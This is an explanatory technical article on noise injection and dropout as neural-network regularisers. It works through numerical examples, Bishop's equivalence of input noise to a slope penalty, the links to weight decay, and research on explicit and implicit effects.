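# Noise Injection and Dropout as Regularisers of Neural Networks: Decision Boundaries and Generalisation

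## What do noise injection and dropout do to a network during training?

Noise injection and dropout both randomly disturb a neural network during training. Noise injection adds small random numbers to the network's inputs or to the signals inside it. Dropout switches off a new random selection of the network's internal units at each training step. Practitioners normally remove the disturbance once training ends. Both methods are regularisers, a term for anything in training that favours some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well, usually to improve accuracy on new data.

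### A small classifier and its training

Take a classifier that sorts points in the plane into class 0 and class 1. Its input $x$ has two coordinates. A hidden layer of three units comes next, and each unit forms a weighted sum of the coordinates, adds a constant, and passes the result through a fixed nonlinear function $\phi$. A common choice for $\phi$ is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The three results $h = (h_1, h_2, h_3)$ are the layer's activations. One more weighted sum turns them into a single score $z$, the logit, and a squashing function turns $z$ into a probability $p$ of class 1:

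$$h = \phi(Wx + b), \qquad z = v \cdot h + c, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

The classifier predicts class 1 when $p$ exceeds one half, which happens exactly when $z$ is positive. Its decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the predicted class changes, is therefore the curve $z(x) = 0$. Larger networks have more hidden layers between $x$ and $z$.

Training adjusts the weights so as to lower a loss, a number that measures how badly the predictions match the labels. For this classifier the usual loss is $-\ln p$ on a point of class 1 and $-\ln(1-p)$ on a point of class 0, so a confident wrong answer costs a great deal. Gradient descent computes how the loss changes with each weight and moves every weight a little way downhill. Computing this over the whole training set at each step is expensive, so in practice the procedure picks a small random batch of examples (a mini-batch), computes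 the average gradient $g$ on it, and updates

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\, g,$$

where the learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Because the batch is random, $g$ is only a noisy estimate of the true gradient. The noisy procedure goes by the name of stochastic gradient descent, or SGD.

Koistinen and Holmstrom explain in *Kernel Regression and Backpropagation Training with Noise* that when there are few training examples relative to the number of weights, weights that make the loss small on the sample may still give a large expected loss on new cases. This is overfitting, which in two dimensions typically looks like a decision boundary that bends around individual stray points. Generalisation is performance on data not used in training, and the generalisation gap is the difference between training and test performance.

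Weight decay is the oldest of the standard remedies still in daily use. It shrinks all weights slightly at each step:

$$w \leftarrow (1 - \eta\lambda)\, w - \eta\, g.$$

For plain gradient descent, weight decay is the same as adding a penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i w_i^2$ to the loss, since the gradient of that penalty is $\lambda w$. Krogh and Hertz explained why it can help in a linear network. Among the weight vectors that solve the training problem, decay selects the smallest, which suppresses components irrelevant to the task. With a well-chosen $\lambda$, it also reduces the effect of random errors in the training targets.

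### Input noise, activation noise and dropout

Input noise changes only the data. For each example in the mini-batch, the procedure draws a random vector $\varepsilon$ from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every coordinate, and trains on the shifted point with its label unchanged:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

Each time a training example comes up, it gets a new draw of noise. Reed and Marks (1999), in *Effects of Training with Noisy Inputs*, say this helps because the network never receives exactly the same input twice and so cannot simply memorise the training set. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, describes the noise as smearing out each data point. Keeping the label fixed assumes that points within a distance of roughly $\sigma$ share a class. Where two classes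 lie closer together than that, the procedure gives the network wrong labels.

Activation noise applies the same operation inside the network. The forward pass runs as usual up to the hidden layer, and the procedure then adds an independent Gaussian draw to each unit's output before passing it on:

$$\tilde{h}_j = h_j + \varepsilon_j, \qquad \varepsilon_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2).$$

Studies differ in where they add the noise. *Navigating Noise* (Ferianc, Bohdal and colleagues, 2023) adds it before the nonlinear function in every layer except the last. The choice matters with ReLU units because a unit whose weighted sum is far below zero still outputs zero when noise is added before the function, whereas noise added afterwards changes its output as it would any other unit's.

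Dropout draws a random switch $m_j$ for each unit, equal to 1 with probability $q$ (the keep probability) and 0 otherwise. It multiplies the unit's output by the switch and divides by $q$:

$$\tilde{h}_j = \frac{m_j}{q}\, h_j, \qquad m_j \sim \text{Bernoulli}(q).$$

The gradient then flows only through the surviving units. A weight attached to a dropped unit gets no update from that example, although other examples in the same mini-batch, with their own switches, may still update it. Dividing by $q$ keeps the average signal into the next layer the same as without dropout. Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014), in *Dropout*, mainly used a different method, which leaves the surviving units unscaled during training and multiplies the outgoing weights by $q$ afterwards. They note that the two versions are equivalent once the learning rate and initial weights are rescaled to match. They give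 0.5 to 0.8 as typical keep probabilities for hidden units. Many other authors quote the dropout rate $1-q$ instead, so a value of 0.8 can mean that either 20% or 80% of units are dropped on average.

All three procedures are normally turned off at test time, so no noise is added to the input, every unit is active, and the same input always gives the same output. Ferianc and colleagues mention an exception, the Bayesian use of these methods, which keeps the randomness on during evaluation.

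### One forward pass in numbers

Suppose the three hidden units output $h = (2.0, 0.5, 1.0)$ for some input, with outgoing weights $v = (1, -2, 0.5)$ and constant $c = 0$. The table shows this layer in a clean pass, one draw of activation noise with $\sigma = 0.5$, and two draws of dropout with $q = 0.5$.

| Pass | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Logit $z$ | $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.82 |
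| Activation noise, draw (0.3, −0.4, 0.1) | 2.3 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 2.65 | 0.93 |
| Dropout, unit 2 off | 4.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 0.99 |
| Dropout, unit 1 off | 0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | −1.0 | 0.27 |

Switching off the first unit flips the predicted class. The three units have eight possible on/off patterns, equally likely at $q = 0.5$, and their logits are 0, 4, −2, 1, 2, 5, −1 and 3. These average 1.5, the logit without dropout.

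The two kinds of noise differ in how they treat large and small activations. Activation noise disturbs every unit by the same typical amount, here 0.5. Dropout disturbs a unit in proportion to its output: the first unit jumps between 0 and 4, a deviation of 2 either way, while the second moves by only 0.5 either way. A unit that outputs zero feels nothing. For this reason dropout counts as multiplicative noise. It multiplies each activation by a random factor $r$ that equals $1/q$ with probability $q$ and 0 otherwise, and the mean and variance of that factor follow in a line each:

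$$\mathbb{E}[r] = q \cdot \frac{1}{q} = 1, \qquad \operatorname{Var}[r] = q \cdot \frac{1}{q^2} - 1 = \frac{1-q}{q}.$$

The variance is about 0.11 at $q = 0.9$ and 1 at $q = 0.5$, and it grows without limit as $q$ approaches zero.

The factor does not have to be an on-off switch. Srivastava and colleagues tried replacing it with a Gaussian factor of mean 1 and variance $(1-q)/q$, so that no unit is switched off completely. Averaged over ten random seeds, the error on handwritten digits (the MNIST benchmark) was 0.95% with the Gaussian factor and 1.08% with ordinary dropout. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, the errors were about the same, at 12.5% and 12.6%. Dropout's effect in these tests therefore seems to depend mostly on the size of the noise and very little on its all-or-nothing form. *Fast dropout training* uses a similar idea to save time, replacing the repeated sampling of subsets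 of units with a Gaussian approximation.

### Origins and the original rationale

Bishop credits Sietsma and Dow (1991) with showing experimentally that noisy training inputs can improve generalisation. At about the same time, Koistinen and Holmstrom tested the idea on a two-class problem in four dimensions with a network of 44 weights. With 44 training points, the network misclassified 28.1% of new cases on average without noise and 18.9% with it; with 176 points, the rates were 21.0% and 14.5%. The lowest error rate any classifier could achieve on this problem was 11.6%. They generated ten noisy copies of each original point in advance, whereas the modern procedure draws fresh noise at each step. They warned against choosing the noise magnitude blindly and set it by a form of cross-validation.

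Noise on hidden units came partly from concern about hardware faults. In *Nets with Unreliable Hidden Nodes Learn Error-Correcting Codes*, Judd and Munro made hidden units misfire at random during training by flipping the sign of their output. The internal representations of different inputs moved further apart, and the networks then coped better with faulty units. A footnote mentions setting the unit's activity to zero as another possible misfire, which is dropout without the rescaling. In 1990 Hanson had published a training rule that treats every weight as a random variable with its own mean and spread, and in *Dropout is a special case of the stochastic delta rule* (2018), Frazier-Logue and Hanson present dropout as an instance of it. Hanson is claiming priority for his own rule, but the two methods are related, because dropping a unit amounts to multiplying all of its outgoing weights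 by the same random factor.

Dropout got its name and popularity from Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012), in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*. They omitted each hidden unit with probability one half each time a training case was presented. On MNIST, the best published result for a plain feedforward network without special tricks was 160 errors on 10,000 test images. Dropping hidden units and capping the size of each unit's incoming weights reduced this to about 130, and also dropping a random 20% of the input pixels reduced it to about 110.

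Hinton and colleagues gave two reasons for the improvement from dropout. One is that it reduces co-adaptation. In ordinary training, a unit can become useful only in combination with several specific others, whose mistakes it corrects, and such combinations tend to fit the training set and fail on new data. With dropout, any of those others may be missing at any step, so a unit has to be useful alongside many different sets of units. Srivastava and colleagues later compared this to conspiracies, where ten plots of five people each are more likely to succeed than one that needs fifty people to play their parts correctly. As direct evidence, they trained two networks to reconstruct digits, one with dropout and one without. The hidden units of the dropout network responded to recognisable strokes and edges, while those of the other showed no clear pattern. This shows that dropout changes the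 features, but it is weaker evidence that better features cause better generalisation, because the two networks had similar reconstruction errors on test data.

The other reason is model averaging. Averaging the predictions of many different networks usually works better than relying on one, but training them all takes a lot of computation. A network with $n$ units contains $2^n$ subnetworks, one for each pattern of switches, all sharing the same weights. Dropout trains a random one on each example, and the full network approximates their average at test time. For a single hidden layer feeding a softmax output (the many-class version of the function that produced $p$ above), Hinton and colleagues state that the full network gives exactly the normalised geometric mean of all the subnetworks' predictions. The three-unit example shows why, since the average of its eight logits is the clean logit.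 In deeper networks the match is not exact. Srivastava and colleagues checked the approximation on MNIST by sampling subnetworks and averaging their predictions, and needed about 50 samples per test image to match a single pass through the full network. In a separate experiment, they varied the amount of training data, which also affects how much dropout helps.

### The explicit and the implicit effect

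Both original reasons are intuitions about units and subnetworks. Later analysis instead divides the influence of noise into two parts, its effect on the loss and its effect on the training steps.

Return to the three-unit layer and suppose that the correct label is class 1. The clean loss is 0.20. Averaged over the eight dropout patterns, the loss is 0.58, because the patterns that push the logit below zero cost far more than the favourable ones save. Training with dropout lowers this average, so it is minimising something other than the ordinary loss. *Dropout Neural Network Training Viewed from a Percolation Perspective* (2025) makes the same point in general terms: once dropout modifies the algorithm, the gradient estimates belong to a different, implied objective. The excess, 0.38 here, is the explicit effect, the penalty obtained by averaging the training loss over the injected noise:

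$$R(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{noise}}\big[\ell(\text{noisy network at } x)\big] - \ell(\text{clean network at } x).$$

Gaussian input noise has an explicit effect too, which for small $\sigma$ comes close to a penalty on steep functions.

Each training step, however, draws one dropout pattern per example instead of using the average over patterns. In the toy layer, the loss under a single pattern ranges from 0.007 to 2.13. The steps therefore vary more than they would without dropout, much as they do when the mini-batch is very small. The implicit effect is any effect that the size and randomness of the steps have beyond that of the average penalty.

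Wei, Kakade and Ma separated dropout's explicit and implicit effects in *The Implicit and Explicit Regularization Effects of Dropout* (2020). They trained LSTMs, a type of recurrent language model now largely superseded, on two small text collections. For each example, they averaged the loss over $k$ dropout patterns instead of using one. This leaves the expected objective unchanged and divides the variance that dropout adds to the gradient by $k$. Performance on held-out text worsened sharply as $k$ grew, which the explicit effect alone cannot explain, although even at $k = 32$ the models overfitted less than models trained without dropout. To restore the lost randomness in a run with $k = 4$, they took the difference between the gradients under two independent patterns, which averages to zero, scaled it to the right size and added it to each step. This returned performance to the level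 of standard dropout.

Some earlier papers use "implicit bias" for the change in the expected loss, which Wei and colleagues call the explicit effect.

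## Why does Gaussian noise act as a penalty on steep functions?

A steep function turns a small change in its input into a large change in its output, so noise on the input scatters its predictions and raises the average loss. In 1995 Bishop made this precise for small noise, using a Taylor expansion.

### The average loss under input noise

Take a network with a single output $f(x)$, a target $y$ and the squared loss $\tfrac12(f(x)-y)^2$. Close to a training input, the prediction on a shifted point is approximately

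$$f(x+\varepsilon) \approx f(x) + \nabla f\cdot\varepsilon + \tfrac12\,\varepsilon^\top \nabla^2\! f\,\varepsilon.$$

The gradient $\nabla f$ lists the slopes of $f$ along each input coordinate, and the matrix $\nabla^2\! f$ holds its second derivatives, which describe how those slopes change. Putting this into the loss and keeping terms up to second order in $\varepsilon$ gives

$$\tfrac12(f-y)^2 + (f-y)\,\nabla f\cdot\varepsilon + \tfrac12(\nabla f\cdot\varepsilon)^2 + \tfrac12 (f-y)\,\varepsilon^\top \nabla^2\! f\,\varepsilon.$$

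Now average over the noise, whose coordinates are independent with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. The term linear in $\varepsilon$ averages to zero. The square $(\nabla f\cdot\varepsilon)^2$ averages to $\sigma^2|\nabla f|^2$, and $\varepsilon^\top \nabla^2\! f\,\varepsilon$ averages to $\sigma^2\Delta f$, where the Laplacian $\Delta f$ is the sum of the second derivatives along each coordinate. So

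$$\mathbb{E}\big[\tfrac12(f(x+\varepsilon)-y)^2\big] = \tfrac12(f-y)^2 + \underbrace{\tfrac12\sigma^2|\nabla f|^2}_{\text{slope penalty}} + \underbrace{\tfrac12\sigma^2(f-y)\Delta f}_{\text{curvature term}} + O(\sigma^4).$$

Bishop credits Webb with an earlier derivation of this result. Bishop's printed formula has an extra factor of one half on the curvature term, which the direct expansion does not produce, but this does not affect the later argument. For a network with several outputs, the slope penalty becomes $\tfrac12\sigma^2\|J\|_F^2$, where $J$ is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs, and $\|J\|_F^2$ is the sum of its squared entries.

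The function $f(x)=x^2$ shows how the two terms behave. At $x=1$, its slope and second derivative are both 2. If the target is 1, the prediction is correct and only the slope penalty of $2\sigma^2$ remains. With $\sigma=0.1$ that is 0.0200, and the exact value is 0.0202. If the target is 5, the prediction is 4 too low, and the curvature term of $-4\sigma^2$ outweighs the slope penalty. Noise then lowers the average loss because $f$ curves upwards, so its average over a neighbourhood is higher than its value at the centre and closer to 5.

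Bishop was unwilling to use the full expression as a training objective because the curvature term can become arbitrarily negative and its gradient takes a lot of computation.

### When the curvature term vanishes

For squared loss, an exact identity holds at any noise level and makes the curvature term easier to understand. The average of a squared error is the squared error of the average plus the variance:

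$$\mathbb{E}\big[\tfrac12(f(x+\varepsilon)-y)^2\big] = \tfrac12\big(\bar f(x)-y\big)^2 + \tfrac12\operatorname{Var}\big[f(x+\varepsilon)\big], \qquad \bar f(x)=\mathbb{E}[f(x+\varepsilon)].$$

Training with noise fits $\bar f$, the average of the network $f$ over the noise, to the targets and penalises the variance of $f$ under the noise. For small $\sigma$, this variance is approximately $\sigma^2|\nabla f|^2$, which gives the slope penalty. Averaging also shifts the prediction by about $\tfrac12\sigma^2\Delta f$, and the curvature term is the effect of that shift on the fit.

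Bishop's main result is that the curvature term is negligible at the minimum. Without noise, the function that minimises the squared loss is the average target at each input, $\mathbb{E}[y\,|\,x]$. With noise, the minimiser differs from this by an amount of order $\sigma^2$. The average of $f-y$ over the targets is then also of order $\sigma^2$, and the curvature term, which multiplies it by another $\sigma^2$, is of order $\sigma^4$. Individual errors $f-y$ may still be large where labels are random. The argument requires a network flexible enough to represent the average target, and enough data to make the averaging reliable. It also applies only at the minimum, because elsewhere the noisy loss and the loss with a slope penalty are different functions of the weights.

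Today's large networks often fit every training target exactly, which removes the curvature term more directly. *Staying on the Manifold* (2025) restates Bishop's derivation for this case and shows that once $f(x_n)\approx y_n$, the factor $f-y$ in that term is approximately zero at each training point. *Noise & pattern* (2025), on detecting anomalies in images, finds a leftover term that is proportional to the size of the error and therefore shrinks as training error approaches zero. Neither argument applies early in training, when errors are large.

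ReLU networks are piecewise linear in their input, so $\Delta f$ is zero except at the kinks where a unit switches on. At a kink the expansion breaks down. For example, a single ReLU with its input exactly at zero has an average output of about $0.4\sigma$ under noise, a shift of order $\sigma$ instead of $\sigma^2$. This affects only inputs within roughly $\sigma$ of a kink, so the average effect over a dataset is still of order $\sigma^2$.

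Murray (1996) considered Bishop's ideal conditions uncommon and simulated both an ideal case and a more realistic one. In the realistic case, the curvature term could influence the trained network, but the slope penalty dominated.

### Linear models: input noise is weight decay

A linear function has no curvature, so the expansion ends by itself and the result is exact. Suppose the training inputs are $+1$ and $-1$, the target is $y=x$, and the model is $f(x)=wx$. Without noise the best weight is 1. With noise, both points give the same average loss,

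$$\tfrac12(w-1)^2+\tfrac12\sigma^2w^2,$$

and setting its derivative $(w-1)+\sigma^2w$ to zero gives

$$w=\frac{1}{1+\sigma^2}.$$

At $\sigma=0.5$ the best weight is 0.8, which gives an average noisy loss of 0.100, compared with 0.125 at $w=1$. The added term $\tfrac12\sigma^2w^2$ is the weight-decay penalty with $\lambda=\sigma^2$, so in this model input noise of standard deviation 0.5 is equivalent to weight decay of strength 0.25.

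With many inputs the result is ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on the squared weights. Along a principal direction in which the inputs have mean square $s^2$, the noise multiplies the weight that plain regression would choose by $s^2/(s^2+\sigma^2)$, so weights shrink most in the directions where the inputs vary least. At $\sigma=0.5$, a direction with $s^2=1$ keeps 80% of its weight and a direction with $s^2=0.01$ keeps about 4%.

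Bishop also proposed training on clean data without the penalty, then correcting the weights once, using the gradient of the slope penalty and the second derivatives of the ordinary loss. In the toy model with $\sigma=0.5$, this moves the weight from 1 to $1-\sigma^2=0.75$, while the exact answer is 0.8. The two differ because the correction assumes small noise. At $\sigma=0.1$ the correction gives 0.9900 and the exact answer is 0.9901.

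Although the routes agree for small noise, Bishop (1995) argued in the technical report *Regularization and Complexity Control in Feed-forward Networks* that an explicit penalty should be the method of choice for most practical applications, ahead of noise and early stopping (halting training before the network fits the data fully). However, computing the penalty's gradient requires differentiating the network's input slopes with respect to all the weights, whereas noise only requires some random numbers.

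### Flat at the data, steep in between

The shrinkage from 1 to 0.8 occurs because the model is restricted to straight lines. A flexible network trained on the same two points with the same noise can reach a lower loss. Of all functions, $\tanh(x/\sigma^2)$ minimises the noisy loss, and at $\sigma=0.5$ it equals 0.9993 at $x=1$. Its slope there is only 0.005, but it is 4 at $x=0$, halfway between the points.

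The penalty applies to slopes at and around the training inputs, so a flexible function can keep it low by being flat there and steep elsewhere. *Staying on the Manifold* also concludes that training with noise favours functions that are flat near the data. This flatness changes the shape of the decision boundary.

Measurements on recent models agree with the formula. *Diagnosing JEPA World Models with Action-Conditioned Predictive Consistency* (2026) studies models that encode an observation into an internal representation and then predict how it will change under a sequence of actions. To first order, adding Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to the observation moves the prediction by a mean squared distance of $\sigma^2$ times the squared size of the Jacobian from observation to prediction. In every task, two estimates of that Jacobian's size were lower for the checkpoint trained with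 Gaussian noise than for the one trained without it. These estimates apply only near the inputs tested.

If the noise is stronger in some directions than others, with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the same derivation gives a slope penalty of $\tfrac12\nabla f^\top\Sigma\,\nabla f$, which is heaviest along the directions where the noise is strongest. *Physiological Noise Augmentation Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Speech* (2026) uses this by adding recorded bodily artefacts to brain signals, so that the decoder becomes insensitive to the directions in which artefacts vary. Noise can also push the slope towards a particular value instead of making it small. *Noise & pattern* trains a network to reproduce images and adds the same noise to the input and the target. The penalty is then on $\|J-I\|_F^2$, where $J$ is the network's Jacobian, so it is smallest when the network passes small disturbances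 through unchanged.

### How close is the equivalence to ordinary regularisers?

An (1996), in *The Effects of Adding Noise During Backpropagation Training on a Generalization Performance*, derived the objective that training minimises when noise is added to the inputs, outputs, weights or weight updates. The penalty terms An found for input noise are related to those of the usual regularisers but differ from them, for example in the curvature term.

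Input noise and weight decay also differ once a network has two layers. Let $f(x)=vwx$, with slope $s=vw$. Input noise adds $\tfrac12\sigma^2s^2$, which depends only on the function. Weight decay adds $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}(v^2+w^2)$, which depends on how the slope is split between the two weights. Its minimum for a given slope is $\lambda|s|$. The two methods give different solutions because the noise penalty grows with the square of the slope, while the minimum decay penalty grows in proportion to its size. For the two-point problem with $\sigma^2=\lambda=0.25$, noise gives a slope of 0.8 and decay gives 0.75. If the true slope is 0.2 instead of 1, noise gives 0.16 and decay gives exactly zero.

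An also showed that weak noise on the outputs changes the objective only by a constant, so it cannot improve generalisation. For squared loss, independent noise of variance $\tau^2$ on the target adds $\tfrac12\tau^2$ to the average loss whatever the weights are. In simulations on one regression problem and one classification problem, input noise improved generalisation on both, weight noise improved it only on the classification problem, and the other kinds of noise had practically no effect.

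The same algebra applies to weight noise, with derivatives taken with respect to the weights, so weight noise penalises networks whose predictions change quickly when the weights move. Orvieto, Kersting and colleagues (2023), in *Explicit Regularization in Overparametrized Models via Noise Injection*, proved that the corresponding curvature term has no influence on the minimum as the noise shrinks under either of two conditions. The first is that the second derivatives of the predictions with respect to each single weight add up to zero, as they do in ReLU networks. The second is that the model has enough parameters to reach the lowest possible loss. They also found that the small-noise approximation fails in very wide networks when every weight is perturbed at once, because the total perturbation grows with the number of units, however small each draw is, and the variance explodes. Perturbing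 one randomly chosen layer per step avoids this.

### How many noise draws does it take?

The formulas average over infinitely many noise draws, while a training run uses a limited number per example. In *On the Inherent Regularization Effects of Noise Injection During Training*, Dhifallah and Lu (2021) worked out how many are enough for a two-layer network simple enough to solve. Its first-layer weights $F$ stay at their random starting values, so training sets only the output weights $w$. Dhifallah and Lu made $\ell$ noisy copies of each example in advance and fitted $w$ to all of them with squared loss and a ridge penalty.

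As $\ell$ grows, the training and test errors converge to those of a network trained once on clean inputs, with two changes. A modified activation function replaces the original one, and the loss gains a penalty

$$\tfrac12\, w^\top R\, w, \qquad R = a^2F^\top F + b^2 I,$$

where the constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the activation function and on $\sigma$. The part with $F^\top F$ equals $a^2|Fw|^2$ and measures the steepness of the linear part of the network's response to its input. The part with $I$ is ordinary weight decay. A function that meets their conditions for the modified activation is the original one averaged over the noise, the same blurring as in the exact identity for squared loss.

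In their simulations, with 500 to 700 input dimensions, the errors reached their limit with between 70 and 180 noisy copies per example, depending on the ratio of hidden units to training examples. Ordinary training with fresh noise draws one copy per example on each pass over the data, so a hundred passes give a number in the same range, although the weights change between draws.

With fewer copies, noise instead moved the peak in test error, which occurs in this model when the network has just enough hidden units to fit its training set exactly. Without noise, the peak occurs when there are as many units as examples, and $\ell$ noisy copies moved it to $\ell$ times as many. Test error had a single minimum as a function of $\sigma$, so more noise was not always better.

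The proof assumes Gaussian inputs and relies on a conjecture that Gaussian variables with matching averages can replace the nonlinear units. Dhifallah and Lu support this conjecture with simulations. The first layer is not trained, so the model also omits any effect of noise on the features that a real network learns.

### Noise on the hidden activations

Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020), in *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections*, extended the derivation to noise at every layer except the output. Number the layers from 0, the input, to $L$, the output. Let $\sigma_k$ be the standard deviation of the noise on the activations of layer $k$, and let $J_k$ be the Jacobian of the network's outputs with respect to those activations. To first order, all the draws together move the output by $\sum_k J_k\varepsilon_k$. The loss has its own matrix $H$ of second derivatives with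 respect to the outputs, and the average cost of the movement is

$$R=\tfrac12\sum_{k=0}^{L-1}\sigma_k^2\,\operatorname{Tr}\!\big(J_k^\top H J_k\big).$$

At this order, products of noise draws from different layers average to zero, so each layer contributes its own term. The $k=0$ term comes from input noise, the case Bishop studied. The remainder contains higher derivatives, interactions between layers, and the counterpart of the curvature term.

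For squared loss, $H$ is the identity matrix and the penalty is $\tfrac12\sum_k\sigma_k^2\|J_k\|_F^2$, which is half the variance that the noise produces at the output, to first order. Scaling a unit's activation up and its outgoing weights down can reduce some of this penalty.

In classification with cross-entropy, the usual loss introduced with the three-unit classifier, the steepness of the logit $z$ counts in proportion to the network's uncertainty. With one logit, $H$ is the single number $p(1-p)$, so layer $k$ contributes

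$$\tfrac12\sigma_k^2\,p(1-p)\,|\nabla_{h_k}z|^2.$$

We can check the formula on the three-unit classifier. Its outgoing weights $(1,-2,0.5)$ have squared length 5.25, and it predicts $p=0.82$ on the example input. With activation noise of $\sigma=0.5$ on the hidden layer, the formula gives a penalty of 0.098, and averaging the loss over the noise numerically also gives 0.098. In the table, the weights and noise stay the same and only the confidence changes.

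| Predicted probability $p$ | Weight $p(1-p)$ | Penalty from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.164 |
| 0.82 | 0.149 | 0.098 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.0065 |

The penalty therefore acts mostly on points where the network is unsure. Bishop's version for input noise uses the slope of $p$ instead of the slope of $z$, with a factor $1/(p(1-p))$ in front, but the two penalties are equal because $\nabla p = p(1-p)\nabla z$.

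For cross-entropy, the curvature term is $\tfrac12\sigma^2(p-y)\Delta z$. It shrinks as training converges, because $p-y$ goes to zero, but it does not become small relative to the slope penalty. On a point of class 1 that the network fits well, $p-y$ has size $1-p$, and the weight on the slope penalty is $p(1-p)$, which is almost the same. *Physiological Noise Augmentation Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Speech* concludes that the slope penalty describes the effect of noise better and better as training converges, but this is true only in absolute terms. The slope penalty is a good description in classification when the logit is nearly linear over the noise cloud, which is the other condition given in that paper.

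The expansion is also inaccurate at points the model classifies confidently. If the earlier inputs $+1$ and $-1$ are now two classes with logit $z=wx$, the factor $p(1-p)$ in the formula falls exponentially as $w$ grows, much faster than $w^2$ rises. A larger weight therefore always lowers the loss plus penalty, and there is no best $w$. The true average over the noise does have a minimum, at $w=2/\sigma^2$, which is 8 for $\sigma=0.5$. At that noise level, about 2.3% of the draws move a point across zero to the other class's side, where a large weight makes the loss very high. These draws stop the weight from growing, but a local expansion around the training point cannot include them.

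### High frequencies and late layers

A penalty on squared slopes also penalises rapid oscillation. The wave $\sin(\omega x)$ has slope $\omega\cos(\omega x)$, so its average squared slope is $\omega^2/2$, and a wave of the same height that oscillates ten times as fast incurs a penalty a hundred times as large. Any reasonably well-behaved function is a sum of such waves (its Fourier decomposition). Camuto and colleagues proved a version of this relation between penalty and frequency for networks, in which the penalty also depends on the distribution of the data, since it measures slopes only where there are data. Gaussian noise thus favours functions made of slow waves, and does so more strongly at larger $\sigma$.

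Adding noise at every layer penalises steepness more in later layers. By the chain rule, the Jacobian $J_k$ from layer $k$ to the output is the product of the derivatives of all the layer-to-layer maps after $k$. The last map appears in every $J_k$, while the map from the input to the first hidden layer appears only in $J_0$. Steepness in a map that appears in more terms adds more to the penalty, so training should leave later layers flatter. Camuto and colleagues tested this in ReLU networks with six layers of 256 units. In the networks trained with noise, the size of each layer's weights, counting only active units, fell steadily from early to late layers. Networks trained without noise had no such ordering.

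The same reasoning suggests that adding noise to every layer should reduce the function's slope with respect to its input more than adding it to the input alone, because a flat late layer makes the whole function flatter. In two-layer networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN (photographs of house numbers), the entries of the input Jacobian were closest to zero with noise at every layer.

### Does the penalty account for the effect of the noise?

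To check the terms that their derivation drops, Camuto and colleagues built 250 randomly initialised six-layer networks with 256 units per layer and noise variances from 0.1 to 4, and gave them small batches from CIFAR-10 or a dataset of Boston house prices. They estimated the full effect of the noise on the loss by averaging over 1,000 draws, then subtracted the penalty $R$ to obtain the remainder. $R$ was larger than the remainder in every case. In ten networks followed through the first 100 training steps, $R$ stayed larger at each step.

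This is weaker than it sounds, because a remainder smaller than $R$ can still be a large fraction of $R$, and because the expansion should work best at the start of training, when wide networks are close to linear.

Training on the penalty directly is a stronger test, and Camuto and colleagues ran two kinds. In the first, the network had to learn a sum of ten sine waves, with frequencies from 5 to 50 cycles per unit of input. They trained it without noise, with noise of variance 0.1 on every layer but the last, and with the penalty $R$ in place of noise, and averaged the results over ten runs. The networks trained with noise learned functions with weaker high-frequency components than those trained without it. Camuto and colleagues interpret this as protection against overfitting. A preference for slowly varying functions does help when the fast variation in the data is noise, but here the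 fast waves were part of the target, so a network that weakened them lost some of the signal.

The other test trained convolutional networks (a design for images) and fully connected networks on SVHN, with the same noise variance of 0.1. Throughout training, the test loss under $R$ closely followed the test loss under real noise, and both differed clearly from the loss without regularisation. A measure of the loss surface's curvature around the current weights also matched, which suggests that the networks followed similar paths under both methods. Both methods also improved calibration, the match between a network's confidence and its accuracy. These results are good evidence that the explicit effect accounts for much of what small Gaussian noise does in networks of this size.

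### The randomness that the average leaves out

The penalty describes only the explicit effect of the noise. Single noise draws also add randomness to the gradient, and *Asymmetric Heavy Tails and Implicit Bias in Gaussian Noise Injections* (Camuto, Wang and colleagues, 2021) found that this implicit effect is harmful.

They explain that additive Gaussian noise on the activations stays roughly Gaussian on the way forward, but the gradient for a weight is the product of two noisy quantities, the activation entering that weight and an error signal coming back from the output. Products of random quantities take extreme values far more often than the quantities themselves, so the gradient noise has heavy tails. A standard normal variable exceeds 5 in size less than once in a million draws, while the product of two independent ones does so about 0.2% of the time. The gradient noise is also lopsided,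 because activation functions respond differently to positive and negative inputs. When they replaced the nonlinear activation functions with linear ones, the heavy tails remained but the noise was no longer lopsided. Averaging over a batch gives limited protection, because a single extreme gradient can dominate the average.

Noise of this kind can make training settle away from the minima of the loss. Camuto and colleagues show this with one weight and the loss $w^4/4-w^2/2$, whose minima are at $+1$ and $-1$. With nearly Gaussian noise, the weight spends most of its time close to the minima. With heavy-tailed noise, the positions where it spends most time shift away from them, and when the tails are also lopsided, the shift is drastic.

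To test this in real networks, they averaged the loss over $M$ noise draws per step, as Wei and colleagues had done with dropout patterns. On the sine-wave task and on MNIST, training loss improved steadily as $M$ rose. They then trained with $M=16$ and added artificial noise to the gradients. Noise with fitted heavy, lopsided tails reproduced the training path of $M=1$. Fitted Gaussian noise did not, and networks trained with it did better than the $M=1$ networks. The damage therefore came from the tails and asymmetry, since added randomness by itself did less harm.

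Regularisers normally raise training loss, so it is a weak basis for judging them. The evidence on held-out data is more limited but supports the same conclusion. On SVHN and CIFAR-10, convolutional networks trained with the explicit penalty consistently beat those trained with noise of variance 0.1. The comparison also included fully connected networks, but the claim is made only for the convolutional ones. In a separate experiment on SVHN with multiplicative noise, networks with larger $M$ did better on test data only as the noise variance grew, and the gradient noise became more extreme at the same time.

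This result partly conflicts with the 2020 experiments, in which noise and the penalty produced nearly the same curves on SVHN at the same noise variance. The learning rates differed (0.001 in the earlier work and 0.0003 in the later), and a consistent gap between noise and the penalty can still be small compared with the gap from an unregularised network.

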